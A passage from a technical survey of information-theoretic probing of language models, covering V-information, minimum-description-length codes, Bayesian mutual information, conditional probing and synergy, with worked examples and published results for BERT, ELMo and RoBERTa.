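$$w_{ij} = \frac{e^{(K r_i)^\top (Q r_j)}}{\sum_{j'} e^{(K r_i)^\top (Q r_{j'})}},$$

where $K$ and $Q$ are trainable matrices of the same size as in the network's own heads. The probability of a tree $a$ is the product of the weights on its links, divided by the sum of the same product over all possible trees:

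$$q(a \mid r) = \frac{\prod_{(i,j)\in a} w_{ij}}{\sum_{a'} \prod_{(i,j)\in a'} w_{ij}} .$$

The number of possible trees is enormous, but the matrix–tree theorem makes the sum over them quick to compute. To estimate the V-entropy without the representation, the paper trains the same probe on vectors that encode only each word's position in the sentence.

A larger neural network put the mutual information between an English sentence and its tree at 31.2 bits. The attention-head probe extracted most of that:

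| Model | Best layer | V-information (bits) | Share of 31.2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 7 | 28.0 | 90% |
| ALBERT | 7 | 27.7 | 89% |
| RoBERTa | 9 | 25.5 | 82% |

ALBERT is a smaller variant of BERT. The pattern was the same for Basque, Tamil and Turkish. On an untrained transformer, the probe could not recover most of the tree, so the accessible syntax comes from training. Forcing $K$ and $Q$ to be equal, as in an earlier type of syntax probe, lowered the best English result to 23 bits, so the earlier probe had understated what an attention head could extract.

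The percentages are approximate because the 31.2 bits are the difference between two trained models' losses. Also, V-information is guaranteed to stay below mutual information only if the family can reproduce the true frequencies of trees without the representation. A probe that builds every tree from independent weights on word pairs probably cannot do this.

The principle also covers only what a head could extract with the best possible weights, which may be more than it does extract. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) gives the example of two systems that both have 1 bit of V-information available, although one always classifies correctly and the other is wrong half the time. When Pimentel and colleagues used the weights of BERT's own attention heads in place of the probe's, no head came close to reproducing the syntax trees. But several heads may each track part of the tree,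 so BERT may still use the syntax available in its vectors.

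## Counting the data and complexity a probe needs

V-information depends on the lowest loss that a family of predictors can reach, but not on how many labelled examples a probe needs to reach it. Suppose a property has four equally common labels, so that guessing gives a loss of 2 bits per label, and the best linear probes on two representations both have a loss of 0.4 bits. The linear V-information is then 1.6 bits for both. But after training on 200 examples, a probe on the first representation may have a loss of 0.7 bits, while a probe on the second has a loss of 1.2 bits. Most people would say the property is easier to extract from the first.

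Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, capture this difference by treating probing as data compression. Alice has the representations and the labels, Bob has only the representations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives the right label a probability of $q$, she can send that label in $-\log_2 q$ bits, so sending all the labels takes as many bits as the probe's total cross-entropy. But Bob does not have Alice's trained probe, so the message must convey the probe too. The length of the whole message is the *codelength*, and a shorter codelength means the property is easier to extract. Alice can convey the probe in two ways.

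### The online code

With the *online code*, Bob trains the probe himself. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, had used this code to measure how well neural networks compress image labels. It works as follows:

1. Alice and Bob agree on a type of probe, a training procedure, a random seed, an order for the examples and a division into blocks.
2. Alice sends the first block of labels with a uniform code, which takes $\log_2 K$ bits per label for $K$ possible labels.
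3. Both train the same probe on all the labels sent so far.
4. Alice uses that probe to encode the next block. Its cross-entropy on the block is the number of bits she sends.
5. They repeat steps 3 and 4 until Bob has every label.

Here is the code for the two representations above, with 800 labels in blocks of 100, 100, 200 and 400:

| Block | Labels already sent | First representation | Second representation |
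|---|---|---|---|
| 100 labels | 0 | 100 × 2.0 = 200 bits | 100 × 2.0 = 200 bits |
| 100 labels | 100 | 100 × 1.2 = 120 bits | 100 × 1.8 = 180 bits |
| 200 labels | 200 | 200 × 0.7 = 140 bits | 200 × 1.2 = 240 bits |
| 400 labels | 400 | 400 × 0.4 = 160 bits | 400 × 0.4 = 160 bits |
| Total | | 620 bits | 780 bits |

The final loss is the same, and the extra 160 bits come entirely from slower learning. Memorising labels does not shorten the code, because the probe encodes each label before training on it.

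### The variational code

Alice could also send the probe's weights. At 32 bits per weight, this is hopelessly wasteful. Blier and Ollivier note that a network with a million weights would take 32 million bits, about 200 times as many as it takes to send the labels of CIFAR-10 with no model at all. The *variational code* saves bits by sending each weight only as precisely as the labels require. Alice and Bob agree on a prior distribution $\alpha$ over the weights $\theta$, and Alice picks a distribution $\beta$ that describes which weights would do. The codelength is

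$$L_\beta = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) + \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\beta}\left[C(\theta)\right],$$

where $C(\theta)$ is the total cross-entropy, in bits, of a probe with weights $\theta$, which gives label $y_i$ a probability of $p_\theta(y_i \mid r_i)$. The first term is the cost of the probe and the second is the cost of the labels. Take a single weight whose prior is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If any value will do, $\beta$ can equal the prior and the weight costs nothing. If it has to be close to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.01, it costs 6.6 bits.

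No choice of $\beta$ can beat the *Bayesian code*, which averages the predictions of all possible weights:

$$L_\beta = \underbrace{-\log_2 \int \alpha(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_\theta(y_i \mid r_i)\,d\theta}_{\text{Bayesian code}} + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\beta \,\|\, \text{posterior}).$$

The posterior is the distribution over weights that follows from the prior and the labels by Bayes' rule. It is usually too complicated to compute, so $\beta$ only approximates it, and a poor approximation makes the code longer. This may be why Blier and Ollivier got much longer codes with the variational method on images: 22.2 kilobits against 4.1 for handwritten digits, and 89.0 against 45.3 for CIFAR-10. Voita and Titov used a different variational method, which also removes units the probe does not need, and their two codes agreed much better.

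### Real and arbitrary tags

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment on ELMo, including the control task that assigns each word type an arbitrary tag. Their probe was an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, and the training set had about 950,000 words. In layer 0, each word's vector doesn't depend on its context. Each cell shows the result for the real task first and the control task second.

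| Layer | Accuracy (%) | Variational code (kilobits) | Online code (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

On layer 1, accuracy on the real and control tasks differs by less than 6 points, but the control task takes more than five times as many bits. The variational method also cut the probe's two hidden layers to 55 and 35 units for the real task, but only to 272 and 260 for the control task.

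On layer 0, accuracy is higher for the control task's arbitrary tags than for the real ones, but the arbitrary tags also have a longer code. Voita and Titov call the accuracy result wrong, but it is better to say that accuracy and codelength measure different things. An arbitrary tag depends only on the word, so a probe that has learned every word's tag could predict it perfectly, whereas the real tag sometimes depends on context that layer 0 lacks. The arbitrary tags have a longer code because the probe has to learn them word by word. With much more text, this would matter less, and the arbitrary tags would probably have the shorter code.

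They also tried ten probe settings, with one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. These are the ranges for layer 1:

| Measure | Real task | Control task |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 97.5–97.8 | 82.0–92.7 |
| Variational code (kilobits) | 82–85 | 468–648 |
| Online code (kilobits) | 87–96 | 477–790 |

For the real task, both codes ranked layer 1 first, layer 2 second and layer 0 last in every setting. Accuracy could not reliably separate layers 1 and 2, whose order changed with the random seed. Voita and Titov conclude that codelength removes the need to search for the right probe settings. Their results support this for ranking layers on the real task, but the control task's online code varied by two thirds. All ten probes were MLPs, so the experiment does not show whether a linear probe would give the same ranking.

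Codelength also separates trained networks from untrained ones. In another experiment, Voita and Titov replaced ELMo's weights above layer 0 with random ones, which lengthened the online code for part of speech on layer 1 from 192 to 294 kilobits. Accuracy fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, though the number of errors nearly doubled.

### The number of labels and the size of the blocks

Codelength depends on how many labels Alice sends. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a string of bits whose label is the parity of some of them (whether an odd number of them are ones). It compares two representations, a noisy copy of the label and the string itself. Suppose the copy is wrong 10% of the time and the string has 100 bits. The copy then needs 0.47 bits per label, however many labels there are.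 With the string, a learner that solves linear equations needs 1 bit for each of 100 independent examples and nothing afterwards. The copy has the shorter code up to about 213 labels, after which the string does.

The same reversal occurs in ELMo. With 461 part-of-speech labels, Whitney and colleagues found the shortest online code on layer 0 (885 nats, against 1,009 on layer 1). With 474,838 labels, the code was much shorter on layer 1 (52,649 nats, against 92,403 on layer 0).

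They propose fixing a target loss $\varepsilon$ instead of a number of labels. *Surplus description length* adds up the loss above the target:

$$\mathrm{SDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \max\left(0,\; L_i - \varepsilon\right),$$

where $L_i$ is the expected loss after training on $i$ examples. In the example with 800 labels, a target of 0.4 bits gives roughly 300 bits for the first representation and 460 for the second. One can also simply count the examples needed to reach the target. For a target of 0.1 nats, this was about 238,000 on ELMo's layer 1 and 475,000 on layer 2, while layer 0 never reached it. A researcher who has too few labels to reach the target at least finds that out. But the target can decide the ranking just as the number of labels did. In the parity example, the noisy copy wins if the target is 0.5 bits and can never reach a target of 0.4.

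Block sizes also affect the codelength. If Alice sent the 800 labels in two blocks of 400, both representations would have a codelength of 800 + 160 = 960 bits, and the difference between them would disappear. Voita and Titov start with 0.1% of the data and roughly double the total at each step, which records the early part of learning in more detail. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026), which probes a time-series model, keeps updating one probe with new examples and a replay of old ones instead of retraining it from scratch at each step. Its codelength therefore also depends on how well that updating works.

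Small early blocks also have a drawback, because a large probe trained on very few examples can do worse than guessing. One of Blier and Ollivier's image networks encoded new labels in fewer bits than the uniform code after 1,000 examples, but it needed 5,000 to make up for the extra bits it had used earlier. Blier and Ollivier reduce the problem by letting the code switch between models as the amount of data grows.

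### What the cost of learning measures

Voita and Titov split the length of the online code into two parts. The first is the number of bits needed to encode the labels with the probe trained on all of them, which is that probe's cross-entropy. They interpret the remainder as the number of bits needed to describe the probe. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, prove that under one condition this remainder is, on average, at least the number of bits needed to describe the trained weights in a code based on how often the training procedure produces those weights from the given inputs.

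The condition is that the trained network gives the training labels at least as much probability as one could assign them given the inputs, the training procedure and the final weights. It fails if the network underfits, or if the labels can be almost fully recovered from the weights. Yang and colleagues expect it to hold in typical training, where many sets of labels lead to the same weights. This is doubtful for weights stored at full precision, because with a fixed seed, changing one label will usually change them slightly. They cannot check the condition directly, so they show instead that the remainder correlated at 0.92 with the gap between training and test loss across 540 image networks. This is good evidence that the remainder tracks overfitting, but weaker evidence that it measures the length of a description of the weights.

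*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the final model's loss on test data instead. When labels are random, a network that memorises them has almost no training loss, so subtracting training loss would attribute nearly the whole online code to the model. Subtracting test loss gives a difference close to zero, because the network has learned nothing that helps with new examples. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar split to whole datasets, separating what looks random to a model with limited computing power from the structure it can learn.

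### Bayesian mutual information

The online code adds up losses over the whole course of learning. One can also ask how much information a learner can extract at a single point, after seeing a given set of examples. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, define this for an agent that starts with a prior over the weights of its predictors and updates it on a dataset $d_N$ of $N$ examples. Let $p_\theta$ be the agent's resulting predictions. The *Bayesian mutual information* is

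$$I_\theta(R \to Y \mid d_N) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 p_\theta(y \mid d_N)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 p_\theta(y \mid r, d_N)\right].$$

The averages are over the true distribution, so the agent's wrong beliefs lower the value. In the example with four labels, the value after 200 examples is 2 − 0.7 = 1.3 bits for the first representation and 0.8 bits for the second. After 400 examples, it is 1.6 bits for both.

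More data usually helps the agent but can mislead it. Suppose nouns and verbs are equally common, and $R$ is a plus or minus sign unrelated to the part of speech. The agent counts nouns and verbs separately for each sign, starting every count at 1. With no data, it gives each label a probability of 1/2 whether or not it uses the sign, so the Bayesian mutual information is zero. Suppose it then happens to see three nouns, all with a plus, and three verbs, all with a minus. If it uses the sign, it now gives "noun" a probability of 4/5 for a plus and "verb" a probability of 4/5 for a minus, and its average loss on new words is 1.32 bits, compared with 1 bit if it ignores the sign. The Bayesian mutual information has fallen to −0.32 bits, and it returns to zero as more examples correct the counts. Mutual information and V-information are both zero throughout, because neither depends on which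 examples the agent has seen.

The data-processing inequality fails for a related reason. In Pimentel and Cotterell's counterexample, the representation is a random count, and the probability of a label depends on how far the count lies above its long-run average. The agent knows this rule but not the average. Subtracting the average from every count is reversible, so the mutual information stays the same. But the agent can now predict as well as anyone could, because it no longer has to learn the average from examples. A pretrained network can help a probe in the same way.

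To test this on real representations, Pimentel and Cotterell trained probes on 50 amounts of data in each of four languages, from a single example to a whole treebank. In English, part of speech was easier to extract from ALBERT than from BERT or RoBERTa. In Basque, Marathi and Turkish, multilingual BERT was about as informative as fastText. Random word vectors needed far more data than fastText, but slowly approached the same value in English. The researchers want to measure such differences between vectors that both identify the word, though in an estimate of mutual information these differences would be pure error.

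With very little data on English dependency labels, BERT and related models had negative Bayesian mutual information, while fastText's was positive. Pimentel and Cotterell attribute this to overfitting, since high-dimensional vectors and a weak prior let the agent fit chance patterns in a small sample. Their approximation probably makes the effect larger because it uses only the single most probable set of weights. A true Bayesian agent would average over many sets and make less confident predictions.

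### Probing as inductive bias

A learner's *inductive bias* is its tendency to prefer some generalisations over others before the data settle the matter. Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, argue that probing should measure how much a representation biases a learner towards the right generalisations for a task. They compare representations by *model evidence*, the probability that a probe with a given prior assigns to all the labels before seeing any of them:

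$$p(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid r_1,\dots,r_n) = \int \alpha(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_\theta(y_i \mid r_i)\,d\theta .$$

Its negative logarithm is the Bayesian code from above. By the chain rule, it is also the online code of a Bayesian agent that updates after every label:

$$-\log_2 p(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid r_1,\dots,r_n) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p\left(y_i \mid r_i, d_{i-1}\right).$$

The left-hand side does not depend on the order of the examples, so the result does not depend on the order or the block sizes, though it can still depend on the prior. In experiments on properties of words, of links between words and of sentences, Immer and colleagues found that fastText sometimes offers a better inductive bias than BERT.

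Ease of extraction also appears to affect what a network learns later. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pretrained Models* (2021) found that the more easily a probe could extract a feature after pretraining, the less evidence a model needed during fine-tuning to start using it.

### When the measures agree with V-information

All these measures require a choice of probe, but they differ in what else can change the result:

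| Measure | Further choices | As the number of labels grows |
|---|---|---|
| V-information | None | Stays fixed by definition |
| Online code | Training procedure, order, blocks | Total grows |
| Variational code | Prior, form of $\beta$ | Total grows |
| Model evidence | Prior | Its negative logarithm grows |
| Bayesian mutual information | Prior | Approaches V-information |

Pimentel and Cotterell prove the last entry under technical conditions, with $\mathcal{V}$ containing every predictor that the prior allows. They object to codelength because the total grows without limit. Dividing by the number of labels solves this, because the online codelength per label approaches the V-entropy given the representation if training finds the best predictor in the family. They raise the same objection to surplus description length, which Whitney and colleagues describe as bounded. The objection holds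 for probes with continuous weights if the target is the lowest possible loss, but a slightly higher target keeps the surplus finite.

With enough labels, then, codelength and V-information should rank two representations the same way if their V-information differs. How many labels are enough depends on how many bits learning the probe adds to the codelength. In classical statistics, learning a model with $d$ parameters from $n$ labels adds about $\tfrac{d}{2}\log_2 n$ bits. A linear probe that separates two labels using BERT's 768 coordinates has 769 parameters, so learning it from 10,000 labels adds about 5,100 bits. That is half a bit per label, which could easily outweigh a difference in V-information. With a million labels, it is less than 0.01 bits per label. Blier and Ollivier warn that deep networks meet none of the formula's assumptions, so it is at best a rough guide for large MLP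 probes.

The measures can also disagree when one representation is a rescaled version of another. Dividing an informative coordinate by 1,000 does not change linear V-information, because a probe can multiply the weight by 1,000. But if the prior on that weight has a standard deviation of 1, moving the weight from 0 to 1,000 would add about 720,000 bits to the variational code, and on a small dataset the shortest code would leave the coordinate unused. Researchers who compare layers with these measures should therefore put the vectors on a common scale first, or check that the ranking stays the same under a different prior.

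## Conditional V-information: what a representation adds to a baseline

Much of what a probe finds in BERT's vectors could also be learned from the word itself. Researchers usually account for this by training a second probe on a simple baseline $B$, such as a vector that depends only on the word, and subtracting this probe's score from that of the probe on the representation $R$. Hewitt and colleagues call this *baselined probing*. The difference is a poor measure of what $R$ adds to $B$, because any information that is in $B$ but not in $R$ lowers it.

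Hewitt's *Conditional Probing and Usable Information* gives the example of a sentence in which "record" occurs once as a noun and once as a verb. A probe on word vectors has to tag both the same way, so it gets one wrong and scores 75%. The representation being tested encodes a word's part of speech only where it is not that word's most common one, and is all zeros elsewhere. A probe on this representation scores 25%, so baselined probing, which subtracts the word vectors' score from the representation's, gives −50 points. But the representation supplies the one tag that the word vectors miss, so a probe given both gets every tag right. *Conditional probing* subtracts the word vectors' score from the score for both together, which gives +25 points.

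### Two probes and a subtraction

The procedure has three steps:

1. Train a probe on the baseline joined to a vector of zeros, $[B; 0]$.
2. Train a probe of the same type on the baseline joined to the representation, $[B; R]$.
3. Subtract the second probe's loss from the first probe's.

The zeros only keep the two probes the same size. Any other constant would do, and so would a smaller probe on the baseline alone. If the loss is cross-entropy, the result estimates the *conditional V-information*, which is a difference between two V-entropies:

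$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B, R) = I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to Y \mid B).$$

This requires a version of V-information for several inputs. Xu and colleagues represent a missing input by the symbol $\varnothing$ and require that the reader may ignore what it is given. With several inputs, that approach needs a separate rule for every combination of missing inputs, and each new input doubles their number. Hewitt and colleagues drop the symbol and put an arbitrary constant $a$ in the place of whatever the reader does not know:

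$$
\begin{aligned}
H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B) &= \inf_{f\in\mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[b, a](y)\right], \\
H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B, R) &= \inf_{f\in\mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[b, r](y)\right].
\end{aligned}
$$

A single rule then covers every combination. For any predictor $f$ in the family and any fixed values of some of its inputs, the family must also contain a predictor that behaves as $f$ does at those values, whatever those inputs actually are. Linear probes satisfy this rule, but an MLP with a frozen, random first layer does not, because that layer mixes the inputs and later layers cannot ignore just one of them. With only one input, the new definition gives the same values as the original.

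Conditional V-information is never negative because, as with a single input, predictors can ignore the representation. It equals conditional mutual information if the family contains every function. It is zero if the representation is independent of the label and the baseline taken together.

### A worked example

Suppose a label consists of three independent fair bits, so there are eight equally common labels and the entropy is 3 bits. The word determines the first two bits and the context determines the third. The baseline holds the two word bits, and the representation holds only the context bit. A linear probe with a softmax can use all of these fully, which gives the following V-entropies:

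| Reader has | V-entropy of the label (bits) | V-information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 0 |
| Baseline | 1 | 2 |
| Representation | 2 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 3 |

Baselined probing gives 1 − 2 = −1 bit, and conditional probing gives 1 − 0 = +1 bit. To see where the gap of 2 bits comes from, subtract one score from the other:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{conditional} - \text{baselined} &= \left[H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B,R)\right] - \left[H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R)\right] \\
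&= H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B,R).
\end{aligned}
$$

The last line is the conditional V-information $I_{\mathcal{V}}(B \to Y \mid R)$, with the roles of baseline and representation reversed. It measures how much the baseline would still help a reader who already has the representation. In the example, it is the two word bits, which this reader can no longer get from the representation. It is never negative, so a conditional score is never below the baselined one if both probes are the best in their family.

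Baselined probing subtracts the same number from every layer's score, so it ranks the layers as plain probing does. Conditional probing ranks them by $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B,R)$, the loss of the probe given both the baseline and the representation, which can produce a different order.

### Lost or only hard to reach

In the example, the representation has lost the word bits, so mutual information gives the same two scores as V-information. The measures differ if the representation still contains the word bits in a scrambled form. Suppose the context also determines two random signs, independent of the label, and each word bit is written as +1 or −1. The representation now holds the context bit, the two random signs, and the product of each word bit with one of the signs. Multiplying each product by the same sign again recovers the word bit, but a linear probe cannot recover it, for the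 same reason that it cannot solve the exclusive-or problem.

| Representation holds | Reader | Baselined (bits) | Conditional (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context bit only | Unlimited | −1 | +1 |
| Context bit only | Linear | −1 | +1 |
| Context bit and scrambled word bits | Unlimited | +1 | +1 |
| Context bit and scrambled word bits | Linear | −1 | +1 |

In the third row, the baseline is a function of the representation, so an unlimited reader who has the representation gains nothing from the baseline. The gap between the two scores is therefore zero, and two separate probes are enough in principle. Pimentel and colleagues estimate their gain this way. In the fourth row, the baseline is still a function of the representation, but a linear probe cannot compute it. The gap is 2 bits, the same as if the representation lacked the word bits.

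The fourth row is the realistic case. A deep layer's vectors almost certainly identify the word, but a linear probe may be unable to use that information. For linear probes, the gap is guaranteed to be zero only if the baseline is an affine function of the representation, because any affine function of the baseline and representation together is then an affine function of the representation alone.

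### Part of speech in ELMo's two layers

Hewitt and Liang suspected that ELMo's first contextual layer gives more accurate part-of-speech tags than its second because the word's identity is easier to read from the first. Hewitt and colleagues tested this using ELMo's input layer, whose vectors do not depend on context, as the baseline.

The experiments covered five properties of English text: part of speech with a coarse set of 17 tags, part of speech with a finer set of English tags, dependency labels, named entities, and the sentiment (positive or negative) of sentences from film reviews. Every probe was an affine function followed by a softmax. Sentiment has one label per sentence, so its probe used the average of the sentence's word vectors. The scores are in bits.

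| Property | Baselined, layer 1 | Baselined, layer 2 | Conditional, layer 1 | Conditional, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, coarse | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Part of speech, fine | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Dependency label | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

For coarse part of speech, conditioning halves the first layer's lead over the second, from 0.04 bits to 0.02. Hewitt and Liang's suspicion was therefore partly right, because much of that lead came from information already in the word vectors. But the first layer still adds slightly more than the second, so conditioning, unlike selectivity, does not reverse their ranking.

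In the sentiment row, the conditional score for layer 1 is 0.17 bits, below the baselined score of 0.18. This would be impossible with the best predictors, because a probe given both inputs can always ignore one, so the difference must be estimation error. The probe on the pair takes an input twice as large, so it can overfit more easily, and sentiment has far fewer labeled examples than properties of single words do. Any other difference of 0.01 bits in the table could also be estimation error.

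### RoBERTa's deeper layers

The effect is clearer in RoBERTa-base, which has twelve contextual layers. The table gives V-entropies in bits, where lower is better. In each pair, the first number is for the layer alone and the second is for the layer combined with the input layer's word vectors.

| Property | Word vectors alone | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 8 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, coarse | 0.336 | 0.145 / 0.141 | 0.117 / 0.109 | 0.129 / 0.108 | 0.161 / 0.116 |
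| Dependency label | 1.468 | 0.827 / 0.763 | 0.627 / 0.593 | 0.633 / 0.598 | 0.746 / 0.682 |
| Named entities | 0.391 | 0.216 / 0.210 | 0.167 / 0.164 | 0.168 / 0.171 | 0.191 / 0.185 |
| Sentiment | 0.643 | 0.645 / 0.633 | 0.545 / 0.549 | 0.467 / 0.462 | 0.583 / 0.563 |

When a probe receives only RoBERTa's representations, part-of-speech information seems to decline after layer 4, with the probe's loss rising by 0.044 bits by layer 12. When the probe also receives the word vectors, its loss rises by only 0.007 bits, so the word vectors can restore about five sixths of the information that seemed lost. The information RoBERTa derives from context stays accessible almost to the end. The finer English tags follow the same pattern.

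Conditioning on the word vectors only narrows the differences between layers for dependency labels, and it doesn't change the trend for named entities or sentiment. Results for those two tasks get worse in the last layers with or without conditioning, so lost word information does not explain the decline.

The data also give a rough idea of the error. Hewitt and colleagues trained probes on two copies of the word vectors, which should have the same loss as probes on one copy, but the losses differed by up to 0.004 bits. The pair also does worse than the layer alone by 0.003 bits for named entities at layer 8 and by 0.004 bits for sentiment at layer 4. Conditioning removes 0.037 bits of the part-of-speech decline, which is well above these errors, but the remaining 0.007 bits are not far above them.

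The whole effect is tiny when measured in accuracy. Layer 4 alone gives 97.6% correct part-of-speech tags, and layer 12 alone gives 96.9%. With the word vectors added, accuracy is 97.7% for each of layers 4 through 11 and 97.5% for layer 12.

Hewitt and colleagues point out that conditional probing also works with other scores, such as codelength. But a conditional codelength can be negative even with perfect training, because the second probe also has to learn weights for the representation. With 768 additional weights and 10,000 labels, this adds about half a bit per label to the codelength, so a representation that provides less information than that would appear to make prediction worse.

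The baseline can be something other than the network's input layer. Garg chooses it according to the scientific question, and *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* uses conditional V-information to ask what one representation adds to another. The score depends on the baseline. For example, the first contextual layer of RoBERTa adds 0.195 bits about part of speech beyond what word vectors provide, but it would add very little beyond layer 4.

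### Unique information and synergy

A positive conditional score can arise in two ways. The representation may hold something about the label that the baseline lacks, or the two may reveal something only in combination. *Partial information decomposition*, which Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, introduced, separates these cases. It divides the information that two sources carry about a label into four parts: information they share, information unique to each, and *synergy*, which neither source provides alone. For a baseline and a representation,

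$$
\begin{aligned}
I(Y;R) &= \text{shared} + \text{unique}_R, \\
I(Y;B) &= \text{shared} + \text{unique}_B, \\
I(Y;B,R) &= \text{shared} + \text{unique}_R + \text{unique}_B + \text{synergy}.
\end{aligned}
$$

Subtracting these equations from one another shows what each kind of probing measures for an unlimited reader:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{baselined:}\quad I(Y;R) - I(Y;B) &= \text{unique}_R - \text{unique}_B, \\
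\text{conditional:}\quad I(Y;R \mid B) = I(Y;B,R) - I(Y;B) &= \text{unique}_R + \text{synergy}.
\end{aligned}
$$

Baselined probing and conditional V-information both cancel the information about the target that the representation shares with the baseline. Baselined probing also leaves out synergy, the information available only from the two together, and subtracts the information that only the baseline has. *Bits and Pieces* (2020) describes the conditional quantity as the information one gets only if one has access to the source in question.

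The three equations do not determine the four parts, so a further definition is needed. In *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026) count at least 19 approaches and find no consensus. Williams and Beer define the shared part by taking, for each label, the smaller of the amounts that the two sources reveal about it, and averaging these over the labels. In the example with three bits, the baseline reveals 2 bits about every label and the representation 1 bit, so they appear to share 1 bit, although they are independent and concern different parts of the label. Liardi and colleagues recount that critics raised this objection early on with a nearly identical case, in which the label is a copy of two independent bits.

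Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying unique information*, start from the idea that unique information should help someone make better decisions. They define the information unique to $R$ as the smallest value $I(Y;R \mid B)$ can take when the relationship between $R$ and $B$ may vary but each one's relationship to the label $Y$ is fixed. In the example, the label determines both sources, so the relationship between them cannot vary, and the unique information is the full 1 bit.

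| Part (bits) | Williams and Beer | Bertschinger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | 1 | 0 |
| Unique to the representation | 0 | 1 |
| Unique to the baseline | 1 | 2 |
| Synergy | 1 | 0 |
| Unique to the representation + synergy | 1 | 1 |

The two definitions give different values for every part but the same value in the last row. A researcher who reports only the conditional score therefore doesn't have to choose between them, but won't know how much of the score is synergy.

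### Synergy that a linear probe misses

This drawback is greater for a limited reader, because a linear probe on $[B;R]$ adds separate contributions from the baseline and the representation, so the effect of one cannot depend on the value of the other. In the exclusive-or example, with one sign as the baseline and the other as the representation, the conditional mutual information is 1 bit, but the linear conditional V-information is 0.

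The same thing could happen with parts of speech. Suppose half the words are usually nouns and half are usually verbs, and each is used in its less common role one time in ten. The word alone then leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. Compare two representations:

- The first works like the one in Hewitt's example. It gives the actual part of speech when a word is in its less common role, and zero otherwise.
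- The second is only a flag, which is 1 when a word is in its less common role and 0 otherwise.

Either representation determines the part of speech once the word is known, so the conditional mutual information is 0.47 bits in both cases. With the first, a linear probe can put a large weight on the representation, which overrides the word's usual tag, so the conditional V-information is also 0.47 bits. With the flag, any weight pushes all flagged words towards "noun" or all of them towards "verb", which improves the prediction for half of them and worsens it for the other half. The best weight is therefore zero, which makes the linear conditional V-information zero. The flag alone carries no information about the part of speech, so all of its 0.47 bits are synergy, which an MLP given both the word and the flag would recover.

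A conditional score of zero with linear probes thus leaves open whether the representation adds information that can only be used in combination with the word. Repeating the experiment with an MLP would test this. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) uses a definition of the shared information that also applies to predictors limited to $\mathcal{V}$. It considers pairs of predictors from $\mathcal{V}$, one for each source, that always output the same probabilities, and takes the lowest loss such a pair can reach. Anything both can predict must be available to $\mathcal{V}$ from either source.

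Synergy is fairly common in current models. In *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026) used Bertschinger and colleagues' definition to decompose the information that the image and the text carry about a model's answer to multiple-choice questions. Across 26 models and four datasets, the part unique to the image was consistently small. Once the text is known, the image adds this unique part plus the synergy, so any sizeable addition must be mostly synergy. Synergy was large on a test of general visual reasoning and on one of two hallucination tests. On the other hallucination test and on medical questions, synergy was lower and the models relied more on the text alone.

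These figures describe the models' own answers, whether correct or not. Xiu and colleagues estimated the four parts with neural networks trained on a few thousand questions at most, so the estimation problems described in earlier sections apply here too.

### One layer against the previous one

A conditional score with the input layer as its baseline measures how much contextual information is accessible at a given layer, but not where in the network that information first became accessible. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, therefore condition each layer $R_i$ on the layer before it. Their local conditional score estimates $I_{\mathcal{V}}(R_i \to Y \mid R_{i-1})$, though they measure it in accuracy.

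Mutual information can't show what a layer adds when the baseline is all the vectors in the previous layer. Those vectors completely determine the next layer, so the conditional mutual information is always zero. A gain can appear only if the probe is limited in what it can compute, or if the baseline is a single token's vector and the next layer brings in information from other tokens.

Kunz and Kuhlmann studied seven BERT models, each trained on one language: Czech, English, Finnish, German, Hebrew, Swedish and Turkish. Their probes were MLPs with 64 hidden units, trained on 1,000 sentences. They tested part-of-speech tagging separately on words with their most common tag and on words with another tag. The probes also predicted the positions of a word's syntactic parent (the word that governs it) and grandparent. The table shows the layer with the highest score, averaged over the seven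 models.

| Score | Most common tag | Other tags | Parent | Grandparent |
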